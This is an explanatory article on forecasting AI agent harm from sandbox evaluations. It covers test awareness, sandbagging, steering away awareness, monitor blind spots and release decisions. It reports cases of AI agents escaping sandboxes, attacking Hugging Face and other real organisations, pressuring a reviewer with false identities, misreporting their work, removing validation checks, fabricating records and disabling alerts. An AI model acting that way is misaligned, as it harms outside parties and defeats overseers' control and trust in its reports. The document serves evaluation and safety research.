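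In 2025, Schoen and colleagues studied how a model's awareness of being tested affects its covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Hobbhahn reports that harmful covert behaviour became more common when they removed this awareness and less common when they added it.

Training against covert actions cut their rate from 13.0% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Over the same training, the share of runs in which the model voiced awareness of being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5% in o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% in o4-mini. OpenAI warns that this increased awareness may confound the results.

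After training, o3 voiced awareness of being tested in 4.5% of its runs. Even if every one of those runs would otherwise have contained a covert action, voiced awareness would explain only 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points by which its rate of covert actions fell. For o4-mini, it could explain up to 5.5 of 8.4 points, or about two-thirds. So most of o3's improvement must have another cause, unless o3 often recognised the tests without mentioning it, which this calculation can't rule out.

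A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that newer models may react more strongly to being told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two of Anthropic's models in a honeypot, an environment with a planted opportunity to cheat. Starting runs with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

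Fable 5.2 also looked excellent on a wider set of honeypots, cheating about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the next-best model, Opus 5.5. But it cheated on an ordinary coding benchmark task that happened to have exploitable flaws. peralice tried only one such task and raised its target score to make honest success harder, so the result doesn't show how often Fable 5.2 cheats on such tasks. The post describes all the findings as very tentative, based on only a couple of days' work.

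At first, peralice took the flagged honeypot runs for grader errors because Fable 5.2's account of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in its code differed from the ones it had described. A model that knows someone will read its report may improve the report without improving the work, which is another reason to grade the files and commands directly.

### When models do worse in tests

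Awareness of being tested does not always make models more careful, so a developer cannot treat a sandbox rate as a minimum. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite effect for one kind of behaviour. At OpenAI, they studied how agents on long tasks respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, and compared test results with comparable decisions in real use.

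Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models heeded warnings less often in the test than in anonymised Codex logs, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The models voiced awareness of being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and in 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

The models' behaviour depended more on what they thought the test was measuring than on whether they recognised that it was a test. Overall, they heeded the warning in 46.1% of test runs. The figure was 61.3% when they correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, and 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting *prompt injection* (hostile instructions hidden in material that an agent reads).

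A note in a file telling the agent to stop could be a colleague's warning or an attacker's trick. If the agent mistakenly thinks it is in a prompt-injection test, ignoring the note will look like the right answer. In the coding company's sandbox, an agent could delete a folder marked "do not remove" for this reason, and the grader would record a harm event that the same agent might not have caused in deployment.

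Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the agents. Telling them only that the run was an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and naming the wrong one lowered it. The models that most often stated a wrong objective also had some of the largest gaps between test and real use.

The experiment shows that an agent's belief about what a test measures can change how often it heeds warnings, but not how much of the gap between test and real cases this belief explains. Telling an agent that a test is about heeding warnings comes close to telling it to heed them, so it influences the agent more than a private guess would. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they matched test and real cases only approximately and studied only six models. If real warnings are clearer or easier to obey, part of the gap is not due to awareness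 of being tested.

OpenAI reports that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so here too the comparison between models carried over better than the rates did.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Schoen and colleagues or peralice. The line that peralice added says that the benchmark measures behaviour, which strongly hints at what a good result would be. Hsu and Arnesen's plain statement gives no such hint. Perhaps models act more safely when they correctly guess that a test measures safety, and less safely when they think it measures something else. This explanation fits all the experiments, but it remains a hypothesis because they used different models and tasks.

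According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude in August 2026 on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. This "Hacker Opus" was no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot, but it would do such things when the prompt said that someone would grade it and a grader was clearly visible in its environment. Testing a model like this in a sandbox with an obvious grader would greatly overstate the risk of ordinary use. Testing it without one would miss the danger in any deployment where software scores the work.

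### Correcting the rate

If awareness differs between the sandbox and deployment, the obvious correction is to reweight the runs. Suppose the coding company tests situations in which the agent could free disk space by deleting another team's files. In 60% of runs, the agent's reasoning mentions a test. It does harm in 1% of those runs and in 4% of the others, so the sandbox rate is

0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 4% = 2.2%.

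If the company expects the agent to suspect a test in only 10% of such situations in deployment, the forecast becomes

0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 4% = 3.7%.

The exact share in deployment has little effect on the forecast here. Across the range that Hsu and Arnesen measured in real use, from 4.6% to 23.5%, the forecast would lie between 3.3% and 3.9%. Errors in the two harm rates can distort it much more.

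One danger is that the aware runs differ from the others in some way unrelated to awareness. Suppose 60% of the scenarios contain an implausibly convenient administrator's password, and the agent recognises all of these as tests. The rest contain only a full disk, and it never suspects them. It does harm in 1% of the password scenarios and 4% of the full-disk scenarios, because the safe choice is obvious only in the former. Awareness has no effect on behaviour here. If deployment has the same mix of scenarios, the overall rate of 2.2% was the right forecast, and the correction has made it less accurate.

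Silent awareness causes an error in the opposite direction. Suppose the agent also recognised the test in half of the runs in which it didn't mention one, and did harm in 1% of that half. Since the average across all the runs without a mention was 4%, it must have done harm in 7% of those in which it didn't recognise the test. With 10% awareness in deployment, the forecast should then be 6.4% instead of 3.7%.

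The correction also treats awareness as a single condition. Given Hsu and Arnesen's result, it would be better to separate runs in which the model guesses the test's purpose correctly from runs in which it guesses wrong, but that leaves fewer runs in each group. Even without this split, fewer runs will be free of any mention of a test as models get better at recognising tests. If 98% of 10,000 runs mention a test, only 200 remain for estimating the harm rate in runs that don't. Eight harm events among those 200 would give a rate of 4%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 8%.

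An experiment gives a more reliable answer than sorting the runs afterwards. The company could prepare each scenario in four versions: unchanged, with the known signs of a test removed, with a statement that it is a test, and with a statement of a plausible but wrong purpose. It would assign runs to the versions at random and compare harm rates across all the runs in each version, whether or not the model mentions a test in its reasoning. Because every version uses the same scenarios, differences in scenario difficulty can't explain a difference in harm rates.

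If the four rates are close, awareness probably matters little for this harm. If they range from 1% to 6%, the sandbox rate depends heavily on presentation, and the forecast needs an error range at least that wide. If the agent still recognises the cleaned-up version as a test, the experiment can't show how it behaves when it suspects nothing.

### Deliberate underperformance

*Sandbagging* means deliberately underperforming on a test. It mainly threatens measurements of capability. Suppose the coding agent fails every attempt to get round the company's permission system, so the company decides it doesn't need a second barrier. If the agent failed on purpose, the test doesn't show that the permission system can stop it.

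According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report discusses the possibility that models underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, either because people instruct them to or of their own accord. A misaligned model might do this to improve its chances of being deployed or to reduce monitoring.

An experiment by Apollo Research shows how a model's awareness of being tested can make deception hard to study. The testers asked o3 to grade a transcript in which o3 itself had sandbagged another test, and told it that it would not be deployed if the sandbagging was discovered. Sometimes o3 graded the transcript honestly only because it correctly inferred that the situation was a test of its alignment. In rare cases it believed the claim that nobody could check its reasoning, and intentionally reported no sandbagging.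 A tester who saw only the honest grades would have overestimated how honestly o3 would act if it believed the stakes were real.

A developer can compare dangerous tasks with harmless ones that need the same skills. An agent that easily repairs a permission system but can't find the simplest flaw in one deserves a closer look. Similar scores on both kinds of task are weaker evidence of full effort, since a model could hold back on both. When forecasting harm, it is safer to treat a capability score as the least the model can do.

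### Making tests harder to recognise

More realistic materials remove some of the cues that a scenario is a test. Business Standard reports that Anthropic now starts some scenarios from real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. The coding company could use its own old tickets, file names and half-finished scripts instead of asking a language model to invent them.

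Sandboxes have to become more realistic as models become more capable. OpenAI observes that an environment may look realistic to one generation of models but be easily identified as artificial by the next, because more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool replies, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed as tests. A developer therefore has to measure recognition again for every new model, even if the sandbox hasn't changed.

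The opportunity to do harm is the hardest cue to hide, because the test depends on it. Basing the opportunity on an incident the company has had is probably the best compromise, since the details are then real.

Igor Ivanov says in a forum comment that he has made tests for scheming that are indistinguishable from production data. He also notes that methods for measuring a model's awareness of being tested differ in sensitivity, so a test that passes with one method may fail with another.

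Ivanov wouldn't much mind if models always expected tests, as long as they couldn't tell tests from real use. If the coding agent behaved equally well in both because it always suspected a test, the sandbox rate would carry over. But constant suspicion can cause harm if the agent also guesses the test's purpose wrongly. For example, it may ignore a colleague's real warning because it mistakes the warning for a prompt-injection test.

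Replaying past conversations avoids many of the cues, as the low detection rate for GPT-5.2 shows. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, whereas a new model tested before release has to continue conversations that an older model began. The new model might notice that the earlier answers don't read like its own.

Replaying an agent's conversations adds the risk that tool replies will be inconsistent. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that a model can notice such inconsistencies, even when the original conversation was real, and change its behaviour.

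A more direct approach is to change the model's internal representation of being in a test. Researchers look for a direction in the model's internal signals that separates tests from ordinary conversations, and weaken it while the model runs, as with the activation steering used to make unsafe versions of a model. The scenario stays the same, so this can show whether that representation was restraining the model's behaviour.

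Anthropic tried suppressing directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations linked to awareness of being tested. According to the Longterm Wiki, suppressing one of them cut voiced awareness from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. The wiki is a secondary source, so these figures need checking against Anthropic's own report. If they are right, the unmodified model showed no misaligned behaviour partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

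This result doesn't show that the model would misbehave 1–9% of the time in real use. Weakening an internal signal may also damage other abilities or affect related ideas, such as a healthy suspicion of fake documents. A sensible control is to weaken an unrelated direction by the same amount and see whether misbehaviour rises as much. If the model still voices awareness of being tested in up to 40% of runs, the intervention hasn't removed that awareness. The result is a good reason to raise the upper end of the error range in the risk profile, but it can't be used as the new rate.

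According to Business Standard, Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that current measures of awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Models may also know more than researchers think about how people monitor them, which would lower confidence that they can't exploit gaps in the monitoring. The company is working on more realistic tests, but intends to maintain other arguments for safety alongside them.

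## Cases where tests and real use disagreed

The conditions for transfer can fail without anyone noticing until an agent does something its testers didn't expect. Several such cases became public in 2026. They show how a test can mislead, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people reported them for being surprising. Nobody files an incident report when a test correctly forecasts an uneventful month, and people rarely file one when a test overstates a risk. Four misleading tests out of 40 would be much more worrying than four out of 40,000, and nobody has published the total. To measure how often sandboxes mislead, developers would have to register forecasts in advance and check all of them, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4.

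### A model that kept trying

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI gave some employees access to an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a known conjecture in geometry. But in use it took unwanted actions that the company's existing tests had not captured, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them publicly. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, got past the restrictions on its sandbox and published the result. Earlier models had given up when they met the same kind of obstacle. This one found a way out after about an hour, so a test that stopped after 30 minutes would have recorded the run as safe.

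The tests didn't meet the condition that test episodes be as long as real ones. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so scaling up the rate from short episodes wouldn't have fixed this. In another task, the model worked around a security check through a series of steps that each looked acceptable, so a grader that judged one command at a time could have passed them all.

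OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model further and added a monitor that reads whole sessions. It reports that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in production, which suggests these tests track real use better than the old ones did. But it gives no figures, and because the model and its safeguards changed together, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement the tests predicted. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards several weeks after it restored access, but it doesn't say how many sessions employees ran, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the rate of circumvention.

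OpenAI also replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged all the misses to be of low severity. One of the misses was a command to end every process the model had permission to end, which timed out before it could run. That miss is minor only if the harm rule counts completed damage and not attempts. OpenAI adds that a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour, so a replay without misbehaviour doesn't always mean that a safeguard worked.

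Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI disclosed the public posting at least ten weeks after it happened. A count of published incidents will therefore miss some recent ones.

### Tests that reached real systems

Estimating risk in a sandbox relies on the assumption that the agent's actions stay in the sandbox. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that their models had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests.

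#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what happened when OpenAI tested several models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in many of the environments, apart from one another. But the agents exchanged messages, reached the internet, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems.

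The first message dates from 12 May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled an outage in July didn't know what it meant, and OpenAI restarted the tests after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these among several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July.

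The messages also undermine the test as a measurement, because runs in which agents share discoveries aren't independent.

The choice of tasks also mattered. Of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Many agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly thought the grader required more, so they continued the attack for no gain in score. An agent working for a customer would have this motive only if it thought it was being scored.

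Not all the agents thought Hugging Face was part of the exercise. Some wrote in their reasoning that it was an outside company, possibly beyond the intended scope, and that the attack was arguably unauthorised. One agent hesitated for this reason, and another told it to go ahead, giving it a six-minute deadline.

#### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs and reports six in which a model gained unauthorised access to real systems. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic concluded in July that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise, and that the cause was closer to an operational failure than to misalignment.

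In September, Anthropic withdrew part of that explanation. It had found a seventh run in a batch of transcripts that the first search missed, and it now thought it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. The four models involved had in fact reasoned quite differently:

| Model | How it treated the real systems | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed the exercise included it | Continued in all four of its runs |
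| Claude Mythos 5 | Kept calling the internet a simulation despite strong evidence | Continued |
| Internal research model | Decided it had reached a replica of the whole internet | Stopped once it realised its mistake |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Treated them as part of the exercise, but never as simulated | Tried eight times to abandon the task, and continued when it couldn't |

Anthropic then reran the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of reruns. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference (67%), but a notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and an explicit message from the operator cut it to zero. A prompt that listed the permitted targets would probably have prevented this incident. Mythos 5 was harder to stop. It didn't meaningfully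 change its actions until the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.

When Anthropic reran the internal model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again only about 5% of the time, even though its original decision to stop had looked like the most reassuring behaviour of the four.

Anthropic had no warning of this from its audits before release. The audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave some signs that it was simulated and others that it was real, so this situation belonged to the uncovered share of episodes, *e*. Anthropic has since built a simulated version, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%.

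Those percentages come from runs in which an automated auditor was actively trying to draw out bad behaviour, so they are not deployment rates. Anthropic doesn't know how often real users create such a situation, so the share *wₛ* is missing. In every harmful run, the model had written, correctly, that the environment or at least the people in it were fake.

In these incidents, one of Anthropic's monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as not real. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. A developer who multiplies an agent's harm rate by a monitor's average miss rate assumes that the two fail independently, but here the same mistake caused both failures.

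Before running the agent, the coding company should test the sandbox's boundary by trying to reach an outside server from every machine inside it. An alarm outside the sandbox can also report any traffic that leaves. Anthropic says checking all the connections beforehand and watching the logs during the runs would have revealed its problem sooner.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents open internet access in its tests and switched off the developers' *cyber classifiers*, the filters that block dangerous requests and actions, because it wanted to know the most that the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious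 code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%, but that figure depends on how many runs each model happened to get. AISI's counts give very different rates:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
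| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left online. A 95% interval for Mythos 5, calculated as if they were independent, would be about 10% to 36%. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one agent's sustained activity, so the actions are closer to a few connected events than to 19 separate ones.

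These rates don't describe the product as sold, because AISI tested configurations that customers can't buy. The tests therefore didn't meet the condition that the tested system must have the same instructions, permissions and safeguards as the deployed one. The task was itself an attack, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI says that it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, and that the evidence is mixed on whether the agents thought they were in a test.

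A forecast for the product would need at least two more numbers. Suppose one customer session in 100,000 sets a similar task, and the safeguards stop 99% of the harmful attempts. The rate for Mythos 5 would then be

0.21 × 0.00001 × 0.01 = 0.000000021,

or about 2 in 100 million sessions. Both added numbers are invented, and either could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The 99% is especially doubtful for an agent that persists. When Anthropic simulated the effect of another safeguard on Mythos 5, the model often responded to a block by trying something similar.

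### Realism and containment

AISI allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools. The test would have underestimated the models' abilities if they had been kept offline, but the connection also let their mistakes reach real people. AISI says it had accepted this risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as they became more capable.

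In a fully live test, a more precise estimate requires more real harm. The coding company needs to observe about 96 deletions to estimate its deletion rate to within 20%. In a sandbox, these would affect only copied data, but on live systems they would destroy real data, compared with the 240 deletions the company expects in a whole month of use. For a harm as serious as an attack on another company, even one event is too many, so nobody can responsibly measure its rate this way.

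Containment can skew a test by making the model's surroundings fake, as well as by leaving out tools and data. A model that correctly concludes that its surroundings are fake may behave worse than it would in real use, as in Anthropic's simulation, or better, as in many safety tests. A live connection makes the surroundings real, but the model may still conclude that they are fake. Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards this conclusion when unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations.

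As a compromise, the company could let the agent read from the internet while a filter blocks and records anything that would change an outside system. The company could then count attempts without allowing the damage, although it wouldn't learn what the agent would have done after succeeding. The filter also has to be one the agent can't get around. OpenAI had intended to give its agents only enough access to install software, but they still reached the open internet. AISI is now adding finer network controls and live monitoring to its cybersecurity tests, and will require a specific reason for any internet access.

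### A trial that found less help than expected

Tests can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. By 2025, leading models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, which raised fears that they could help novices do dangerous work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models gave novices this kind of help in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus.

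Four of the 77 people with access to the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, the trial's main measure, compared with 5 of the 76 without access (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%, and the team had assumed 40.4% and 18.8% when planning the trial.

The result is less decisive than it sounds, because so few people in either group succeeded. The 95% interval for the success rate with the models reaches only about 13%, which rules out the predicted 27%. But the interval for the ratio between the two groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the ratio the forecasters expected, 2.25 (27/12). The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work was, but they may have been right about how much the models would help. The team calculates that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

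Other measures suggest a modest benefit. People with the models had a higher completion rate than those without them at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of people with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (*p* = 0.059). After seeing the low success rates, the team added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that the models multiply the chance of success in a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

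The written tests didn't account for the person who has to use the answers. Experts write the questions in technical language and can spot a wrong answer, but a novice may not know what to ask or when to doubt the reply. In one task, the models frequently recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. The condition for transfer that failed here was that a correct answer would have the consequence people had assumed.

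Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and both the models and people's skill with them have improved since. But the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, so a novice working alone would face obstacles that these participants didn't. A developer assessing a 2026 model could start from the factor of 1.4, but would need a much wider range than 0.74 to 2.62, because that range covers only the uncertainty about mid-2025 models.

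## Using the estimate in a release decision and checking it afterwards

To use a sandbox rate in a release decision, a developer multiplies the rate by the expected number of episodes and sorts the resulting harms by severity. The developer then compares the forecast for each severity level with a limit set before seeing the results, because limits chosen afterwards tend to be just above the forecast.

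### From a rate to a decision

The coding company's weighted forecast was 5 deletions per 10,000 tasks, with a 95% interval of 2 to 12. In a month of 200,000 tasks, that means about 100 deletions, with a range of 40 to 240. The company isn't sure that its copied tools behave like the real ones, so it doubles the upper end to 480. Suppose nine in ten of the forecast deletions are level 1, the rest are level 2, and no run contained a level 3 deletion:

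| Severity | Forecast for the month | Upper end, doubled | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: engineers restore the data within an hour | 90 | 430 | 500 |
| Level 2: a team loses a day's work | 10 | 48 | 20 |
| Level 3: customers lose data permanently | None seen | At least 120 | 1 in 10 years |

Level 1 is within its limit even on the cautious figure, but Level 2 is within its limit only if the sandbox estimate is about right. The company could run more episodes to narrow the range, or start with 80,000 tasks a month, which would bring the cautious figure down to 19.

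More testing won't help for level 3, because ten years of use is 24 million tasks, and showing that the rate is below one in 24 million would take about 72 million runs without a failure. The company has to take away the agent's permission to erase backups, and then assess the permission system instead of the agent.

The company should also run the old agent in the same sandbox with the same grader, because comparisons often carry over to deployment better than rates do. But a comparison can't replace the fixed limit. If the company accepts every new agent that is at most 20% worse than the last, the fifth new agent could be about 2.5 times as harmful as the original.

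OpenAI made a comparison of this kind in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission. The quoted interview gives no rates, so outsiders can't tell how large a regression OpenAI would have accepted.

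### When one event would be catastrophic

Expected harm is a sensible guide to level 1 deletions, because the company has dozens of them every month and can budget for the average. It is a poor guide to events that would end the company or kill people, because no company goes through enough of them for the harm to average out.

Suppose a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million tasks and the system handles 200,000 tasks a month. The expected number of catastrophic failures is only 0.02 a month, but over three years it is 0.72, which means a 51% chance of at least one.

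The chance of a catastrophe can be very different even when the expected number is the same. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent has a hidden flaw that causes the catastrophe once in a million tasks, and that without the flaw it never happens. The expected number over three years is again 0.72, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 10%. Halving the number of tasks would cut the risk from 51% to 30% in the first case but barely change it in the second, where the company should spend its money looking for the flaw. For catastrophic harms, it is therefore better to set a limit on the chance of at least one event over the whole deployment, and to record how much of that chance comes from uncertainty about the rate.

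OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets limits on capability instead, so the company doesn't have to estimate a rate that it can't observe. A system with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new ones. Before OpenAI deploys a High system, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so somebody still has to decide how small the remaining risk must be.

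### Staged release as a measurement

Releasing a system to a small group first lets the developer measure how often problems occur with real tools, people and consequences. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one to the next. During limited internal use, the company found the faults in its long-running model that its tests had missed.

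Suppose the coding company tightens its agent's permissions and runs 200,000 new sandbox episodes, two of which contain a level 2 deletion. The raw rate is 1 per 100,000. The company doubts that the result will carry over, so it counts it at a tenth of its weight, as 0.2 harms in 20,000 episodes. It also adds half a harm as a weak prior, as in Jeffreys smoothing. Then it gives the agent 50,000 real tasks, and three of them contain a level 2 deletion. The new estimate is

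(0.2 + 0.5 + 3) / (20,000 + 50,000) = 3.7 / 70,000,

or about 5 per 100,000, compared with 1 per 100,000 in the sandbox. The 95% interval is 1.3 to 12. (It comes from a gamma distribution, with the number of harms as its shape and the number of episodes as its rate parameter.) For a month of 200,000 tasks, that means about 11 level 2 deletions and possibly 24, so the company still can't be confident of staying under its limit of 20.

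The pilot caused only part of the increase. Before the pilot, the discount and the added half harm had already brought the estimate to 3.5 per 100,000, because half a harm raises the rate much more in 20,000 episodes than in 200,000. The interval at that point ran from 0.02 to 15, so the pilot mainly ruled out the very low rates.

A pilot's results may not carry over to wider use either. The first users are often employees who know the agent's weaknesses and watch it closely, so they may see a lower rate of harm than other users would. A pilot can also cause real harm. At the upper end of the earlier interval, 50,000 tasks would have produced seven or eight level 2 deletions, and the company should have decided before the pilot that it could accept that many.

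### Choosing the discount

The weight given to the sandbox makes a large difference (rates per 100,000):

| Weight of the sandbox result | Before the pilot | After the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| One tenth | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| One hundredth | 26 | 6.8 |

A team that picks the weight after seeing the pilot can choose almost any answer between 2 and 7, so it should fix the weight first. The best basis is how far earlier sandbox forecasts missed. On a logarithmic scale, a count of *K* harms leaves a variance of roughly 1/*K* in the estimated rate. If the typical error of past forecasts, beyond what chance explains, is *τ* on the same scale, then doubtful transfer adds *τ*². The sandbox result is therefore worth as much as *Kw* real harms, where

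1/(*Kw*) = 1/*K* + *τ*², so *w* = 1/(1 + *Kτ*²).

With two sandbox harms, a weight of one tenth suits a sandbox whose forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of 8. If they are typically wrong by a factor of 2, the weight should be about a half. The formula is rough for counts this small, but it shows why a fixed weight can mislead. Suppose the company runs 2 million sandbox episodes and finds 20 harms. At a weight of one tenth, those episodes would count as 200,000 and outweigh the 50,000 real ones, even though the sandbox is no more realistic than before. With typical errors of a factor of 8, the formula lowers the weight to about 1%.

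However many episodes the developer runs, the sandbox estimate can never be more informative than observing 1/*τ*² real harms. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 for its replays of past conversations. If the errors followed a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, even these replays would be only as informative as observing about three real harms. That is still useful when the harm is rare, because observing three harms at a rate of 1 per 100,000 takes about 300,000 real episodes.

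The discount widens the estimate's range but doesn't move its centre, so if past forecasts have mostly missed in one direction, the developer should shift the estimate as well. The developer can't assume that the sandbox rate will be too low, since Hsu and Arnesen found that six models ignored warnings more often in tests than in real use. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use directly, which should eventually let it measure the discount for this kind of behaviour. A discount measured for ignored warnings may be wrong for data leaks, so each kind of harm needs its own record.

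### Scoring forecasts after release

A developer can learn its usual error only if it writes forecasts down before release and checks all of them, including the dull ones. The record needs the harm rule, the version of the grader, the group of users, the dates of the measurement and a probability for each possible count. For the pilot of 50,000 tasks, three forecasts would have assigned these probabilities:

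| Forecast | Chance of no harms | Chance of exactly three |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 per 100,000 | 61% | 1.3% |
| Sandbox at full weight | 57% | 3.0% |
| Sandbox at one tenth | 42% | 8.1% |

The more probability a forecast gave to what happened, the better its logarithmic score. After three harms, the heavily discounted forecast scores best. After none, it would have scored worst of the three forecasts, so a developer can't get good scores just by making every range very wide. One result is little evidence, but over dozens of harms and releases the developer can calculate which weight would have scored best and use it next time.

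OpenAI says that its replays occasionally produce errors roughly ten times the usual size, and that this makes them less trustworthy for deployment decisions. When the method predicts a sharp rise in some fault, the rise may be real or may come from the simulation. It makes sense to read the flagged transcripts and replay the current model as a check before cancelling or approving a release.

### What should trigger a halt

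The company's limit of 20 level 2 deletions a month corresponds to five in a pilot of 50,000 tasks. If the company halts the pilot at the tenth deletion, it will stop only 54% of pilots in which the agent's true rate is twice the limit. If it halts at the sixth, it will stop 93% of them, but also 38% of those in which the rate is exactly at the limit. Halting at the sixth is better for a company that can easily go back to the old agent, because a needless halt delays it by only a few days.

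A single level 3 deletion should be enough to stop a release. So should a missing safeguard, or a kind of harm that isn't in the risk profile, since such a harm shows that the sandbox missed a situation. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off for eleven months. Any forecast that relied on them would have been wrong for those chats from the first day.

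It also matters what a developer does when it can't tell whether an alert is real. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI told its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. In most organisations, the system keeps running while people discuss a doubtful alert. OpenAI's rule covers training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. Monitoring these activities adds an estimated 20% to their computing cost.

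The conditions for restarting belong in the same document. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, when Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks in 2026, it built a new classifier to monitor them before resuming most of the work. Some environments stayed paused until someone could review them by hand, and others until an improved classifier was ready.

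### What developers and regulators ask for now

In December 2026, OpenAI was combining fixed tests, observation during training and use, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour. Infobae reports that these agents caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records. In a separate internal case, which few people writing scenarios by hand would have thought of, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent switched off security alerts because they arrived through Slack.

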